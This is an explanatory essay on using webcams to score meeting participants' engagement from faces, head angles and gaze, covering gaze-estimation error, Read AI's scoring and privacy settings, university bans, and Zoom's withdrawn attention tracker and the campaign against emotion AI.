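# Face and eye tracking to measure engagement in meetings and consumer products: the privacy case against it

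## How a camera turns faces and eye movements into an engagement score

Camera-based engagement measurement means filming people's faces and eyes and turning the footage into a number for how attentive or interested they seem. Meeting assistants such as Read AI do it during video calls, some teaching tools do it in online lessons, and advertising researchers do it with panels of viewers. Builders of these tools want to restore the sense of an audience's reactions that a lecturer loses on a video call, when facing a hundred small pictures or switched-off cameras. The main objection is privacy. A camera half a metre from someone's face records a great deal, the person usually cannot check what the software infers from it, and those inferences may reach an employer, a teacher or an advertiser. How serious this objection is depends partly on what the software does.

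### Detecting, identifying and interpreting a face

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face and where it is. Facial recognition matches that face against stored faces to identify the person. Facial expression analysis describes what the face is doing, such as smiling or frowning, and works on strangers. Emotion recognition infers a feeling from the expression. Researchers treat these as separate problems. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, list detection, recognition and expression analysis separately, each with its own history of uneven errors across demographic groups. In everyday speech, "facial recognition" often refers to all of them.

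An engagement tool needs to detect a face and analyze expression, head position or gaze. It can do this without identifying anyone, but people in a meeting have usually joined under their own names, so the score is still attached to a known person. A company can therefore truthfully deny using facial recognition and still keep a record of how bored a named employee looked.

### From video frame to score

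A video is a series of still frames, often 30 a second. In each frame, the software finds the face and places landmarks at fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips. A developer tutorial from Vonage (2022), a communications-software company, uses MediaPipe, a Google toolkit that places 468 landmarks and estimates the depth of each, producing a rough three-dimensional mask from a flat picture.

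The position of the mask gives three head angles. Yaw is the turn left or right, as in shaking the head. Pitch is the tilt up or down, as in nodding, and roll is the lean of an ear towards a shoulder.

A person's eyes can point in a different direction from their face, so many systems also estimate gaze. Dedicated eye trackers typically shine infrared light at the eye and compare the position of the pupil with the reflection on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. A webcam has no infrared lamp, so most current webcam methods use a neural network trained on many pictures of faces with known gaze directions. The network estimates a pair of gaze angles directly from a new picture. Calibration, in which the user looks at or clicks on a series of dots, adjusts the estimate to that user's eyes and screen.

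For *Analyzing Participants' Engagement during Online Meetings Using Unsupervised Remote Photoplethysmography*, Vedernikov, Sun and colleagues (2024) recorded 24 real work meetings on Zoom. In each meeting, which lasted about an hour and a half, seven to nine social-services employees talked with a consultant about stress at work. An open-source program called OpenFace produced 328 numbers for every frame. Most described points around the eyes. Others gave gaze direction, head position and rotation, and the strength of 17 "action units", small facial movements such as raising the corners of the lips. A single frame may catch a blink, so the researchers averaged each number over two seconds.

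These numbers don't indicate engagement by themselves, so psychology students watched the face videos and rated engagement by moving a joystick between −10 and +10. A high rating meant the participant was speaking, trying to take a turn, or listening with nods and murmurs. A middle rating meant the participant looked at the speaker and appeared to listen, or looked away but still seemed attentive. A low rating meant the participant looked away or had closed eyes and appeared not to follow, perhaps while opening emails. The researchers discarded five-second segments in which the rating varied widely, sorted the rest into low, medium and high, and trained a model to predict the class. The model therefore estimates how a trained student would have rated the same face.

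The best version was right 96% of the time. It combined head position and facial movements with heart-rate data, which the researchers extracted from the same video by tracking faint changes in skin colour with each pulse. The 96% figure probably overstates how well the method works. Always answering "medium" would have been right about 65% of the time, because that was the correct answer for about 65% of the stretches. The test was also subject-dependent, meaning the model had trained on other footage of the same people. The heart-rate windows ran to four minutes, so neighbouring stretches shared nearly all their heart-rate data. Accuracy could be a good deal lower on people the model hadn't seen.

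### A score from head angles alone

Some scoring rules are far simpler. The one in the Vonage tutorial uses no trained engagement model and no gaze, only yaw and pitch. Each angle θ, measured away from facing the camera, earns points:

- below 10°, the angle earns 2 points;
- from 10° up to 30°, it earns 2 − 0.05 × (θ − 10);
- from 30° upwards, it earns nothing.

The attention score is the yaw points times the pitch points, so it runs from 0 to 4. Someone who faces the camera squarely gets 4. Turning 20° towards a second monitor reduces the yaw points by half a point, which lowers the score to 1.5 × 2 = 3. Bending 20° over notes as well lowers it to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With a level chin, the score is 2.1 at a yaw of 29° and drops to zero at 30°.

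It is hard to think of anything in human attention that corresponds to that sudden drop in the score. The rule also uses no eye data, so a person who dozes upright in front of the camera gets full marks, while a diligent note-taker with their head bent at 35° gets none. This is a demonstration, and Vonage invites developers to change the thresholds and suggests adding iris movement. Still, it shows that a number labelled "attention" may be based on very little information.

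### How far off the gaze estimate is

Gaze would catch some of what head angles miss, provided the estimate is good enough. Researchers give the error as an angle, and the distance on the screen follows from it:

error on the screen = viewing distance × tan(error angle)

At a viewing distance of 60 cm, an error of one degree moves the estimated gaze point by about 1 cm, and an error of four degrees moves it by 4.2 cm. A 14-inch laptop screen is roughly 30 cm wide. If the speaker's picture takes up a quarter of that width, 7.5 cm, with an email window right beside it, a listener looking at the speaker's face in the middle of the picture is looking 3.75 cm from the email. An error of 4.2 cm towards the email would place that listener's gaze in the inbox, and an equal error the other way would record someone reading near the edge of the inbox as looking at the speaker.

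An error of four degrees is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary webcam in late 2026, though results vary enormously. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, on Chiasm, the tracker their company develops. They had 505 people look at dots on their home computers, play a three-minute game that encouraged head movement, then look at dots again. A smaller group did the same with WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) used WebGazer on a national sample and measured error as the distance between each viewer's average gaze and everyone else's on the same picture. *Marker-free eye-gaze estimation using a single image and depth from defocus* (2026) lists a neural network for laptop cameras that needs no personal calibration.

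Two smaller tests had much worse results. In *Measuring Browser Webcam Gaze Honestly*, Chen and Brat (2026) tested two browser trackers on one user. In *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026) tested a 2016 version of WebGazer with 20 people on one laptop. In a separate study, *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) recorded readers with a webcam and an EyeLink, an infrared laboratory tracker, at the same time.

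| Tracker and setting | Error | On a screen at 60 cm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink infrared tracker, laboratory | 0.46° | 0.5 cm | Serrano-Carot and colleagues |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.3° | 2.4 cm | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
| Chiasm, after the game | 3.6° | 3.8 cm | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
| WebGazer, national sample (median) | 3.7° | 3.9 cm | *Human versus Computer Vision* |
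| Laptop camera, no calibration | 4.0–4.1° | 4.2–4.3 cm | *Marker-free eye-gaze estimation using a single image and depth from defocus* |
| WebGazer, after calibration and after the game | 4.3–5.9° | 4.5–6.2 cm | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
| Two browser trackers, one user | 6.5–11° | 7–12 cm | Chen and Brat |
| WebGazer (2016 version), one laptop | 10–14° | 10–15 cm | Psarra and colleagues |

The studies measured error in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between infrared and webcam trackers is large by any of these measures. With Chiasm's 2.4 cm error, a typical estimate would still fall inside the speaker's picture, but after the game the average error was large enough to reach the picture's edge, and for the 42 participants with glasses it was nearly 5 cm. Unlike people in a meeting, these participants had just calibrated the tracker and were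 looking at dots after being told to hold still.

Webcam experiments that split the screen into halves or quarters tend to work, as Serrano-Carot and colleagues note, and telling whether a face is turned to the screen or the door should be easier still. A developer can argue that a meeting tool doesn't need to know which word someone is reading. But a manager would presumably want to know whether someone is looking at the speaker or their inbox, and both are on the same screen.

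Averaging readings over a long meeting removes only some of the error. In the first experiment by Serrano-Carot and colleagues, the webcam's horizontal readings differed from the infrared ones by just 0.25° on average, with a standard deviation of about 5°. The average was small partly because the webcam pulled readings on both sides of the screen towards the middle, so the errors cancelled. They would not cancel for someone who spent an hour looking at one side. Vertical readings were off by an average of 3.5° in one direction, an error that more data of the same kind will not remove.

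A low average error can also make a tracker look better than it is. People at a screen mostly look near its middle, so a program that always guessed a person's average gaze would seldom be far off. *Adapting Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation to Narrow-Range, Long-Duration Screen Viewing* (Prescott, Avramidis and Narayanan, 2026) tested this approach on 105 long recordings and found an error of 1.78°. Five published single-frame models, which the team retrained and then calibrated on 20 known points per recording, had errors between 1.77° and 1.82°. A model without calibration had an error of 2.99°. The team's own method, which estimates changes in gaze from known reference points, lowered the error to about 1.6°, so the problem may well shrink.

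The error also varies between groups of people. Akgül and colleagues tested five gaze models and found the largest gap in error between faces labelled Caucasian and faces labelled Afro-American. The models' training data held about nine times as many images of Caucasian faces as of Afro-American faces. Gaps between men and women were generally smaller. Belopolsky and Perdreau found no reliable difference by region of residence, which is some reassurance about Chiasm, but region is a poor proxy for ethnicity.

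### Attention, engagement and rapport

Even a perfect gaze estimate would be a measurement of eyes. The words on the dashboard refer to something else.

Attention is concentration on one thing at the expense of others. Tools infer it from a face turned to the screen, open eyes and gaze on the speaker. Engagement also includes interest and participation, and the usual evidence for it is speech, nods and facial reactions. The two can differ. On the joystick scale that Vedernikov and colleagues used, a silent person who looked at the speaker and listened to every word could score in the middle.

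Rapport does not belong to one person at all. Reverdy, Silem and Cassell (2026), in *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale*, define it as "a sense of mutual connection and harmony between individuals". Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, insisted that it exists only in interaction, and divided it into three components, each with its own visible signals:

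- **Mutual attentiveness** is a shared focus on one another. The signals are gaze towards the other person, a body turned to face them and a forward lean.
- **Positivity** is mutual friendliness and care. Smiles and nods stand for it.
- **Coordination** is the sense of being in step. Its signals are mirrored posture, matched timing of movements and smooth turn-taking.

One component of rapport can easily be present without the others. Teenage boys trading insults attend closely to each other without any warmth, and old friends in a heated argument can be well coordinated without being at all positive. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed that new acquaintances judge rapport more by warmth, and people who know each other well judge it more by coordination. If so, software that counts smiles would be better suited to a first sales call than to a meeting of a team that has worked together for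 ten years.

Coordination is also the hardest component to count. An observer can tally gaze and smiles as separate acts, but for coordination Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal recommended having human judges watch the interaction and rate it as a whole. A webcam makes this harder because it crops out most of the body. It also sits above the screen, so nobody can look at a colleague's picture and into the camera at once. The meaning of the signals also depends on the setting. Eye contact goes with liking between cooperating peers but can be a threat between rivals. Whether software can infer the states behind these signals is contested.

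### Capture, inference and use

Privacy can suffer at three points in the chain, and a safeguard at one of them may do nothing for the others.

Capture, the collection of images or measurements, is dangerous because it can record much more than its purpose requires. Vedernikov and colleagues recovered heart rate from webcam video to within about five beats a minute on average, and they write that the method can be applied to any recorded facial video. Their participants wore a pulse sensor for comparison, so they knew their heart rate was being measured. People in an ordinary recorded meeting would not know if someone extracted their pulse from the recording years later.

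Inference, the step from a measurement to a claim about the person, can do harm even if every image stays on that person's own computer. A "low engagement" score can be wrong, for example when the person was taking notes, but a correct score may reveal boredom, illness or a bad night that the person had chosen not to mention. Better accuracy would therefore reduce errors but make this exposure worse.

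Use covers who receives the result and what they do with it. In the Vonage demonstration, each participant's computer analyzes their face every half second and sends their individual score to everybody in the call. According to the tutorial, a developer could also store the scores. *Engage AI* (Stairs, Mangla and colleagues, 2021) describes a classroom system built on the same Google toolkit. Video stays in the student's browser, landmark data such as the shape of the lips and eyes go to a server, and the lecturer sees only what percentage of the class looks happy or drowsy. One lecturer told a joke when drowsiness reached 80%. If the readings had been linked to names, a lecturer could have used them to grade participation.

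The system still draws an inference from each student's face and sends the face data off the student's machine. Most students who tried it said they were comfortable with it. Their most common request was to see on their own page, in real time, what data the lecturer was getting.

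## Read AI: a meeting assistant that scores participants

Read AI, a Seattle company, makes an assistant that joins calls on Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, records them and writes up notes. It also scores how participants are reacting, and in most countries it bases this partly on their faces. The founder, David Shim, had the idea during the pandemic, on a video call he didn't need to be on. He told the podcaster Omer Khan that he was browsing the sports site ESPN when he noticed familiar colours reflected in another participant's glasses. He enlarged that person's picture and saw that they were on ESPN too. This made him think that software might also be able to tell when someone had stopped listening.

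Shim's first product was a free panel that showed live scores next to the Zoom window. Only about 5% of users were still using it after 30 days, and adding transcripts and video never raised that figure above 10%. Shim said people believed the scores but didn't know what to do when they saw them drop from 75 to 62. The company then turned to written summaries. In *Read.ai is adding 50k users per day*, Shim told Andrew Warner that the company was gaining 50,000 new accounts a day and that 30-day retention had reached 80%.

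The scores now also affect the notes, which give more prominence to topics that made listeners nod. Shim told Warner that customers mostly don't want to see how this works and just want good notes. Many people therefore presumably install Read AI for the notes, but it also scores everyone else on the call.

### What goes into the scores

Sentiment is Read AI's estimate of how positively or negatively people feel, based on their facial expressions, head movements, body language, and use of positive or negative words. Engagement is its estimate of how involved and interested they are, based on the same facial and bodily signals, the pitch, volume and intonation of each voice, and each person's share of the talking. The Read Score combines the two. A score above 80 is good, 70 to 80 is okay, and anything below 70 is poor.

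The company calls the Read Score a "scientific measure of the meeting's effectiveness", but the score includes Sentiment, so it depends on what a meeting is about as well as how well it goes. A manager who clearly explains redundancies to an attentive team should still expect poor Sentiment.

When Warner suggested that the software tracks people's faces as well as their head movements, Shim answered that it looks at head orientation. Shim also said that "we don't look at your face" and that the company does no facial recognition. It may well be true that the company does no facial recognition, because scoring expressions doesn't require it. But the claim that it doesn't look at faces is hard to reconcile with help pages that list facial expressions among the signals.

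### Testing the rule for people who look away

According to Read AI's published rule, participants who look away from the screen but keep their head still are usually focused, for example on a second monitor. If they move their head a lot, they are usually distracted, perhaps by a phone or someone else in the room. This is less strict than the Vonage rule, which deducts points for any head turn beyond 10°.

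Shim told Warner that the software doesn't mark down people who take notes on paper, because a notepad stays in one place and the software recognizes the lowered head as a "fixed position." That should work while they write. But people taking notes tend to look up at the speaker every few seconds, which moves the head a lot. Their score depends on whether the software detects the regular return to the same spot or only the amount of movement, and the published rule covers only the movement.

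A person who listens closely while shifting in their chair and looking around the room gets a lower score, and the rule does not distinguish them from someone checking a phone.

Someone who keeps their head still while reading unrelated email on a second monitor counts as focused. If the email is on the main screen, they aren't looking away at all, and a typical webcam gaze error of about 4 cm is too large to distinguish an inbox from the speaker's picture beside it. The other ESPN reader on Shim's call was given away by the reflection in their glasses, and would probably have passed this test because their head position would have revealed nothing.

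Read AI qualifies both halves of the rule with "usually". Gaze is also only one signal among several, so the email reader might still lose points for a blank face or for saying nothing. Some of these mistakes may cancel out across a large audience, but they won't for a habitual fidgeter, who is misjudged in the same way in every meeting.

### Two worked examples

Each participant also gets a Participant Score, an individual version of the Read Score. Read AI explains it with two examples. In the first, you hear that another team is getting a bonus. Your Sentiment is 82 because you are pleased for them, your Engagement is 75 because the news isn't about you, and your Participant Score falls between 75 and 82. In the second, your own team is getting the bonus. Your Sentiment is 88, your Engagement is 89, and your Participant Score is 92.

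No average of 88 and 89 can be 92. A weighted average gives Sentiment a share *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives Engagement the rest:

score = 88*w* + 89(1 − *w*) = 89 − *w*

The result must lie between 88 and 89. To get 92, *w* would have to be −3, so feeling positive would sharply lower your score. With those weights, the other example would score −3 × 82 + 4 × 75 = 54, far below the company's stated range.

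Read AI says that high Engagement, for example 80 or more, will "amplify" the Sentiment score. If that means simple multiplication, the boost here is about 4.5% (92 ÷ 88 ≈ 1.045). The company gives no formula, so participants can't reproduce their own scores. They also can't tell whether going from 79 to 80 on Engagement makes a small or large difference, or how amplification affects the score of someone who is paying close attention but is unhappy about what they hear.

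The examples are also a little odd as measurements of a meeting. Two colleagues could listen equally well to the same bonus announcement, but one would score 92 and the other between 75 and 82, depending on whose bonus it was. A manager comparing their scores would mainly learn which of them was getting the bonus.

### Evidence that the scores are accurate

Read AI's help pages on the scores cite no validation study, which would test the scores against an independent measure of attention or mood. The company says it uses "well-established methodologies" and its own models, but it doesn't name the methodologies. Its *Methodology* index lists six articles on how the product works, and none of their titles indicates a validation study.

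Shim told Warner that the company first trained its software on publicly available meetings, but these mostly showed the speaker, and it needed listeners' reactions. It then hired actors, but their smiles were too big for an ordinary meeting. Next it looked for subtler material and paid people to label it, at first through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Later it hired people to watch whole meetings and describe their impressions. The software therefore learns to predict an observer's judgment, which may be wrong, as with the joystick ratings that Vedernikov and colleagues used.

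Shim cites customers' opinions and choices as evidence for the scores. Early users told the company that the scores were accurate, and he told Warner that people who compare several assistants on one call choose Read AI nine times out of ten. But people who choose an assistant for its notes haven't checked whether it was right that a colleague was bored. If anything, the retention figures are evidence against the scores, since few people kept the product when it offered only scores.

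The company has also said that it adjusts for culture. According to Web3 CMO Stories, a podcast that interviewed Shim, Read AI uses "cultural sentiment baselines" so that a score means the same in Brazil and in Belgium. That would address a serious worry about reading faces across countries, but the claim needs published data, and Read AI's pages on the scores contain none.

### The case for audience feedback

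Shim defended the scores to Khan by saying that a salesperson with a 16-inch display can't see whether everyone on a large call is interested. University teachers who had moved their classes online wanted to know when students had stopped paying attention, so that they could stop for questions or split the class into groups. Read AI gives the similar example of a presenter who can't see an audience smiling and nodding at a slide.

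Shim also argues that a transcript alone can mislead. A client who says "that's interesting, let me get back to you" looks like a promising lead in the transcript, even if they barely spoke and spent the call looking elsewhere. Read AI also suggests using talk time to notice when a teammate is saying very little, then asking them a question to bring them in.

These are real problems, and the lecturers in the Engage AI study had the same one. But a presenter with two hundred listeners needs to know how the whole audience is doing, which doesn't require a score for each named person. Read AI also scores individuals. On one product page, it says up to 40% of participants are disengaged, and it offers alerts about guests with low participation and the option to remove them from recurring meetings. Some people would be delighted to be dropped from a meeting they never needed, as Shim once would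 have been, but an employee already worried about their job might take it as a bad sign.

### Who can switch the scores off

Read AI says that account holders can turn off Sentiment, Engagement and the Read Score at any time, and that it then stops calculating them. This is a better safeguard than hiding the numbers, but it has limits, most of which concern who owns the account.

In a company workspace, administrators choose the default settings and can prevent members from changing them, according to Read AI's *What are all of the settings and permissions available with Workspaces*. Switching the scores off also makes the transcript worse, because the software detects changes of speaker less accurately and can no longer tell apart several people who joined from one conference room. Switching them off affects only future meetings, so existing reports keep their scores.

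A person's account settings apply to the reports they own, so someone who has switched the scores off is presumably subject to a colleague's choice when they join that colleague's meeting. A guest without an account has no such setting. They can turn off their camera, which removes gaze and head position, but the software still uses their words and talk time. It is hard to see what an Engagement score could mean for someone who sits silently with the camera off.

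In the EU and the UK, Read AI doesn't use meeting video or facial analysis for any score, and it bases Sentiment and Engagement on verbal cues alone. The EU bans most inference of emotions from biometric data at work, although Read AI's help pages don't give that as the reason. The pages sometimes refer to "users in" the two regions and sometimes to "meetings in" them, so it's unclear whether Read AI analyzes video when someone in Paris joins a call that someone in Chicago is recording. The European version shows that the company can sell its scores without analyzing faces. It would be useful to know how much less accurate those scores are, because if the difference is very small, the case for filming everyone else is weak.

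### What guests learn, and what they can do

When the assistant joins a call, it usually posts a message in the chat. Read AI's *Admitting and Removing Read from a Meeting* says the message states that the meeting is being recorded, names whoever invited the assistant and explains how to remove it. Read AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the company also tells people that the meeting is being "measured". Neither description of the notice mentions faces or emotions, so a guest could read the message carefully and not realize that software was scoring their expression.

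People who join late may not see the message, and it doesn't appear if the chat is off. When a user records through Google Meet's built-in recorder, one person instead confirms in a pop-up that everyone has agreed. Read AI's desktop and phone apps don't post a message either, though they record only audio. An employer can have the assistant email outside guests in advance with a chance to opt out.

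The assistant normally appears in the list of participants with its own video tile, so Bucknell University's *How do I disable Read AI* goes too far, at least for current versions, in describing the chat message as the only sign that the assistant is present. But users can rename the assistant, and a guest might not recognize it.

Any participant can type "opt out" in the chat, without the host's approval, and the assistant then leaves and deletes everything it captured, according to Read AI. This stops the recording for everyone. There is no command that keeps the notes and drops the scoring, so a guest who objects only to the scoring has to end the note-taking in front of the whole call. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, written after a lawsuit against Fireflies, a rival assistant, warns that people may feel pressure to say nothing. A job candidate or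 a new employee would probably feel that pressure most.

A guest's position is weaker after the meeting. In the part of its policy that covers US states with privacy laws, Read AI tells participants without accounts to ask the meeting host to delete a report, and gives an email address for further help. For guests in Europe with whom it has no contract, its legal basis for drawing inferences about them is its own "legitimate interest" in serving its customers. It doesn't, however, share meeting information for targeted advertising without consent.

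### Who sees individual scores, and for how long

During a call, the live dashboard lists each participant by name, with their talk time, whether they arrived late, and an Engagement score from when they were speaking. Normally only people with access to the meeting report can open the dashboard. But according to Read AI, the account holder can have the assistant post a link in the chat that lets anyone who has it watch, even without an account.

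After a meeting, participants can see their own Participant Score next to the meeting's average. In a two-person call, each person can use that average to work out the other's score. If the meeting's Engagement is 72 and yours is 84, and both people count equally, the other person scored 2 × 72 − 84 = 60. Employees would probably mind this most in one-to-one meetings with a manager.

Reports can reach more people than a guest might expect. Owners can share them automatically with everyone on the calendar invitation, including people who didn't attend. Read AI warns that anyone else who adds the assistant to the meeting can edit and reshare the report unless the owner has made it private.

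By default, teammates and managers can't see one another's reports. Read AI explains that an administrator can open a team's reports to its managers or to the whole team, and can separately get access to every report in the workspace. Managers who want to know how their team's meetings are going only have to ask the administrator. Shim told Warner that people take criticism of their speaking style better from software because they don't have to wonder whether it will affect their job, but that reason no longer applies once their manager can open the report.

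How long Read AI keeps data depends on the customer's plan. On the free plan, it keeps the text of reports for up to two years and deletes recordings after 180 days. On paid plans, it keeps reports until the customer deletes them, unless the customer's organization has set its own limit. The company's privacy policy doesn't quite match these terms. It sets a two-year maximum for audio, video and anything derived from them, but then says data from paid accounts stays until the customer stops paying or asks for deletion.

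A guest who sees no video in a report can't assume that none exists. According to Read AI's *Why can't I see recordings in my report*, the company needs the video to produce the report even on plans without playback, and a customer who upgrades within 30 days can then watch it. During that time, the company holds the kind of footage from which Vedernikov and colleagues extracted a pulse.

### Universities that have blocked it

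Many American universities have banned or blocked Read AI. The University of Memphis found that the product's terms of service violated the university's data security and privacy policies (*Read AI Termination for University Users*, 2024). Vanderbilt disabled Read AI on 18 November 2024 after a risk analysis, two weeks before it disabled Otter.ai and other assistants (*Third-party AI add-ons for Zoom and Teams to be disabled*, 2024). Chapman prohibited it in August 2025 and reported that hosts and participants had found the assistant unwelcome, especially when it started recording (*Security Notice Regarding Read AI*, 2025).

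Much of the irritation concerns how the product spreads. According to UT Dallas' *Read.ai Removal*, the assistant emails a report to everyone who attended a meeting, and a recipient who clicks through to read it may end up creating a trial account with their university login. The new account then tries to join all of that person's future meetings, whether or not they attend or know about it. Shim told Khan that Read AI was adding about 12 million accounts a year with almost no spending on advertising, and this process presumably accounts for some of that growth.

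Read AI responds in *The Privacy-First Meeting Notetaker and AI Assistant* that the assistant is visible in every meeting and that any attendee can remove it. One complaint no longer applies on Zoom, where the assistant can now join only if the person who invited it is in the meeting and signed in.

These bans provide little evidence of how universities view scoring faces. Case Western Reserve University's *Learn about upcoming third-party AI note-taker application block* lists five reasons for blocking Read AI and similar products, including automatic joining, missing contracts and the transfer of recordings to outside companies. None mentions engagement or emotion. Vanderbilt and Chapman steered people to Zoom's own AI Companion, as did the University of Wisconsin–Madison in *UW–Madison blocks 3rd party AI services for enhanced security*. These universities were willing to let software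 summarize their meetings if it came from a supplier they had approved. It is hard to tell from their notices whether they would have accepted engagement scores from the same supplier.

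## Zoom, HireVue and Microsoft: features withdrawn after objections

Zoom, whose AI Companion several of those universities recommended, once offered its own attention score. It removed the score in April 2020, during a public dispute about its privacy practices. Two other companies have withdrawn features that, unlike Zoom's, analyzed faces. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, stopped scoring applicants' facial movements, and Microsoft stopped selling emotion inference to most developers. The companies gave different reasons, which matter because a company that drops a feature for adding too little may bring it back once the technology improves.

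### Zoom's attention indicator

Zoom called the feature "attendee attention tracking". While someone was sharing a screen, the host saw an indicator beside the name of any participant who had gone more than 30 seconds without Zoom open and active. According to Winona State University's *Attention tracking in Zoom meetings*, the host could also look up an "attentiveness score" afterwards, the percentage of time each person had presumably been paying attention.

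Zoom's attendee attention tracking did not read faces or eyes. The help text in WesternU's *Attendee Attention Tracking on Zoom* says that the feature "doesn't use any audio or video tracking", and Winona State's guide says the same.

Zoom's attention-tracking feature was a poor measure of attention. FenderBender's *Zoom Updates User Privacy and Security* (2020), relaying a Consumer Reports article, says the host got an alert even when a participant had clicked away to follow a document for the meeting. Someone who left Zoom open and read a phone would not have triggered an alert, nor would someone who checked their email for 25 seconds at a time.

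Few people outside offices had reason to care about Zoom's attention tracker until the pandemic. In a letter to users, Zoom said that daily meeting participants had risen from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologized in the same letter for falling short on privacy and security. Zoom said in its list of changes, quoted in NUS's *Can I track my attendee's attention?*, that it had "permanently removed" the tracker. Posey attributes the removal to privacy concerns in *The Bounds of Facial Analysis Tech in the Age of Video Calling*.

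Two years later, campaigners were describing the attention tracker as face tracking. Fight for the Future's *Letter to Zoom on Emotion Analysis Software* praised the company for having "canceled face-tracking features", and Digital Trends' *Privacy groups slam Zoom's plans to monitor your emotions* repeated the claim. The mistake can be traced through a Fight for the Future campaign email, which makes the same claim with a footnote to Zoom's help page on attention tracking. Zoom did little to correct it. When vzhang1 asked on Zoom's developer forum, in *Question about the removed feature Attendee Attention Tracking*, whether the feature had tracked facial expressions, the reply was that the details weren't available there.

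Zoom's 2020 removal of its attention score suggests that people can object to such a score simply because it reports on them to the meeting host, even when no camera is involved. Because the score didn't use face analysis, its removal isn't a precedent for giving up face analysis.

### Zoom's interest in emotion analysis

On 13 April 2022, Zoom launched Zoom IQ for Sales, which Zoom (2022) described as the first version of a technology with other possible uses. The news site Protocol reported that Zoom also planned to add emotion recognition. According to Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform* (2022), Zoom was researching how to build it into future products and had pointed Protocol to studies suggesting that the field had improved.

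The tool on sale analyzed transcripts and the timing of speech after the call had ended, not faces. Rodgers explains in *Zoom Announces Customer Experience Platform Innovations* that its Engagement Score used the share of talk time, the delay before a response and the number of speaker changes, while its Sentiment Score counted positive and negative speech. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish this product from the research. Raconteur, for instance, presented the campaigners' letter as a demand to stop the sales tool.

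Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, sent that letter on 11 May with 27 other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They asked Zoom to commit publicly by 20 May not to implement emotion AI. They objected mainly to the research, but also to the transcript scores. Caitlin Seeley George, Fight for the Future's campaign director, told TechTarget (*Privacy groups urge Zoom to abandon emotion AI research*) that the sales tool might misread disabled people, people from other cultures and non-native speakers of English.

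### Whether better accuracy would answer the letter

The letter makes five objections: that emotion analysis is pseudoscience, that it discriminates, that it manipulates people, that employers and schools could use it to punish them, and that it puts their data at risk. The press release (Fight for the Future, 2022) quotes Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another signatory, who calls the software "unscientific, simplistic rubbish" but says it would have no place in meetings "even if it did work". His second point raises the question of which of the five objections would still apply if the software worked.

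The charge of pseudoscience is the one objection that better accuracy would answer, provided the tools were accurate about emotions and not just expressions. The letter says that facial expressions are often disconnected from emotions, a claim that psychologists have tested at length. If so, a program could detect every scowl and still not distinguish anger from concentration. Two companies that sell such tools largely concede this. Patrick Ehlen of Uniphore told Raconteur that no AI system can read a person's internal emotional state with a high degree of accuracy. Gorish Aggarwal of Sybill said that his product detects behaviour, such as nodding, with up to 95% precision, and that nobody can tell from a face alone whether someone is afraid or angry. Limiting the claim to behaviour is sensible, but a salesperson who sees a nod flagged as engagement will still infer what the person feels.

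Discrimination is harder, because it depends on accuracy for each group, which an average can hide. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 60% of the time for the rest, who might have a facial palsy or come from somewhere the training data barely covered. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If the developer raises the first figure to 99% and leaves the second unchanged, overall accuracy rises to 95.1%, but the gap between the groups grows from 35 points to 39. Equal accuracy would answer the complaint about stereotypes, but it wouldn't help a worker with depression whose manager passed them over for promotion after the software correctly marked them as low in mood.

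Better accuracy would make the third problem, manipulation, worse. The letter accuses Zoom of helping businesses "capitalize on users and close deals faster", and a seller gains more from knowing exactly when a buyer wavers than from guessing. Ehlen replies that sellers have always watched buyers' reactions, and that video calls shrink everyone's face to a tiny window. Those points are fair, but across a table the buyer can also read the seller and knows that the seller is looking. Uniphore says its product is opt-in. Sybill's notice tells people that the call is being recorded and that notes are being taken, but it mentions AI only if the user chooses to.

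In their letter, the campaigners worry that employers or schools will discipline people for "expressing the wrong emotions". Accurate software wouldn't mark an attentive employee as bored, but it would make a bored one easier to catch. Whether that counts as a harm depends on what an employer is entitled to know. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, also a signatory, argues in the press release that how a person performs is the employer's business, but whether to disclose feelings is the person's own choice. Aggarwal gives the campaigners some support. He advises against using Sybill on internal calls or wherever there is an imbalance of power, and says using it in a job interview would be wrong because the candidate couldn't refuse.

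The data security objection doesn't depend on accuracy in the way the letter's first objection does. If anything, greater accuracy raises the risk, because hackers and government agencies would want a reliable record of people's moods more than an unreliable one. But even false scores can hurt someone if they leak. Collecting less data or deleting it sooner would reduce the risk.

Greater accuracy would therefore remove one objection, weaken two, and leave two at least as serious. The letter lists "pseudoscience" first. The word is effective in a campaign, but leading with it makes the case depend on the objection that better engineering is most likely to remove. Better engineering would weaken Leufer's position less.

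### Zoom's silence, and its products in 2026

Zoom didn't respond to TechTarget's request for comment and declined an interview with Raconteur. On 29 June 2022, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, invited Zoom to answer the letter, but Zoom did not respond (*Zoom did not respond to a letter*, 2022).

Zoom's rules have since moved much closer to the campaigners' position. By March 2026, its *Acceptable Use Guidelines* (2026) prohibited customers from using its AI features to infer a person's emotional state from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics "based on non-text inputs", which covers faces and tone of voice. The campaigners may deserve some credit for this, but so may the European Union, whose ban on most emotion inference at work makes a similar distinction between bodily data and text.

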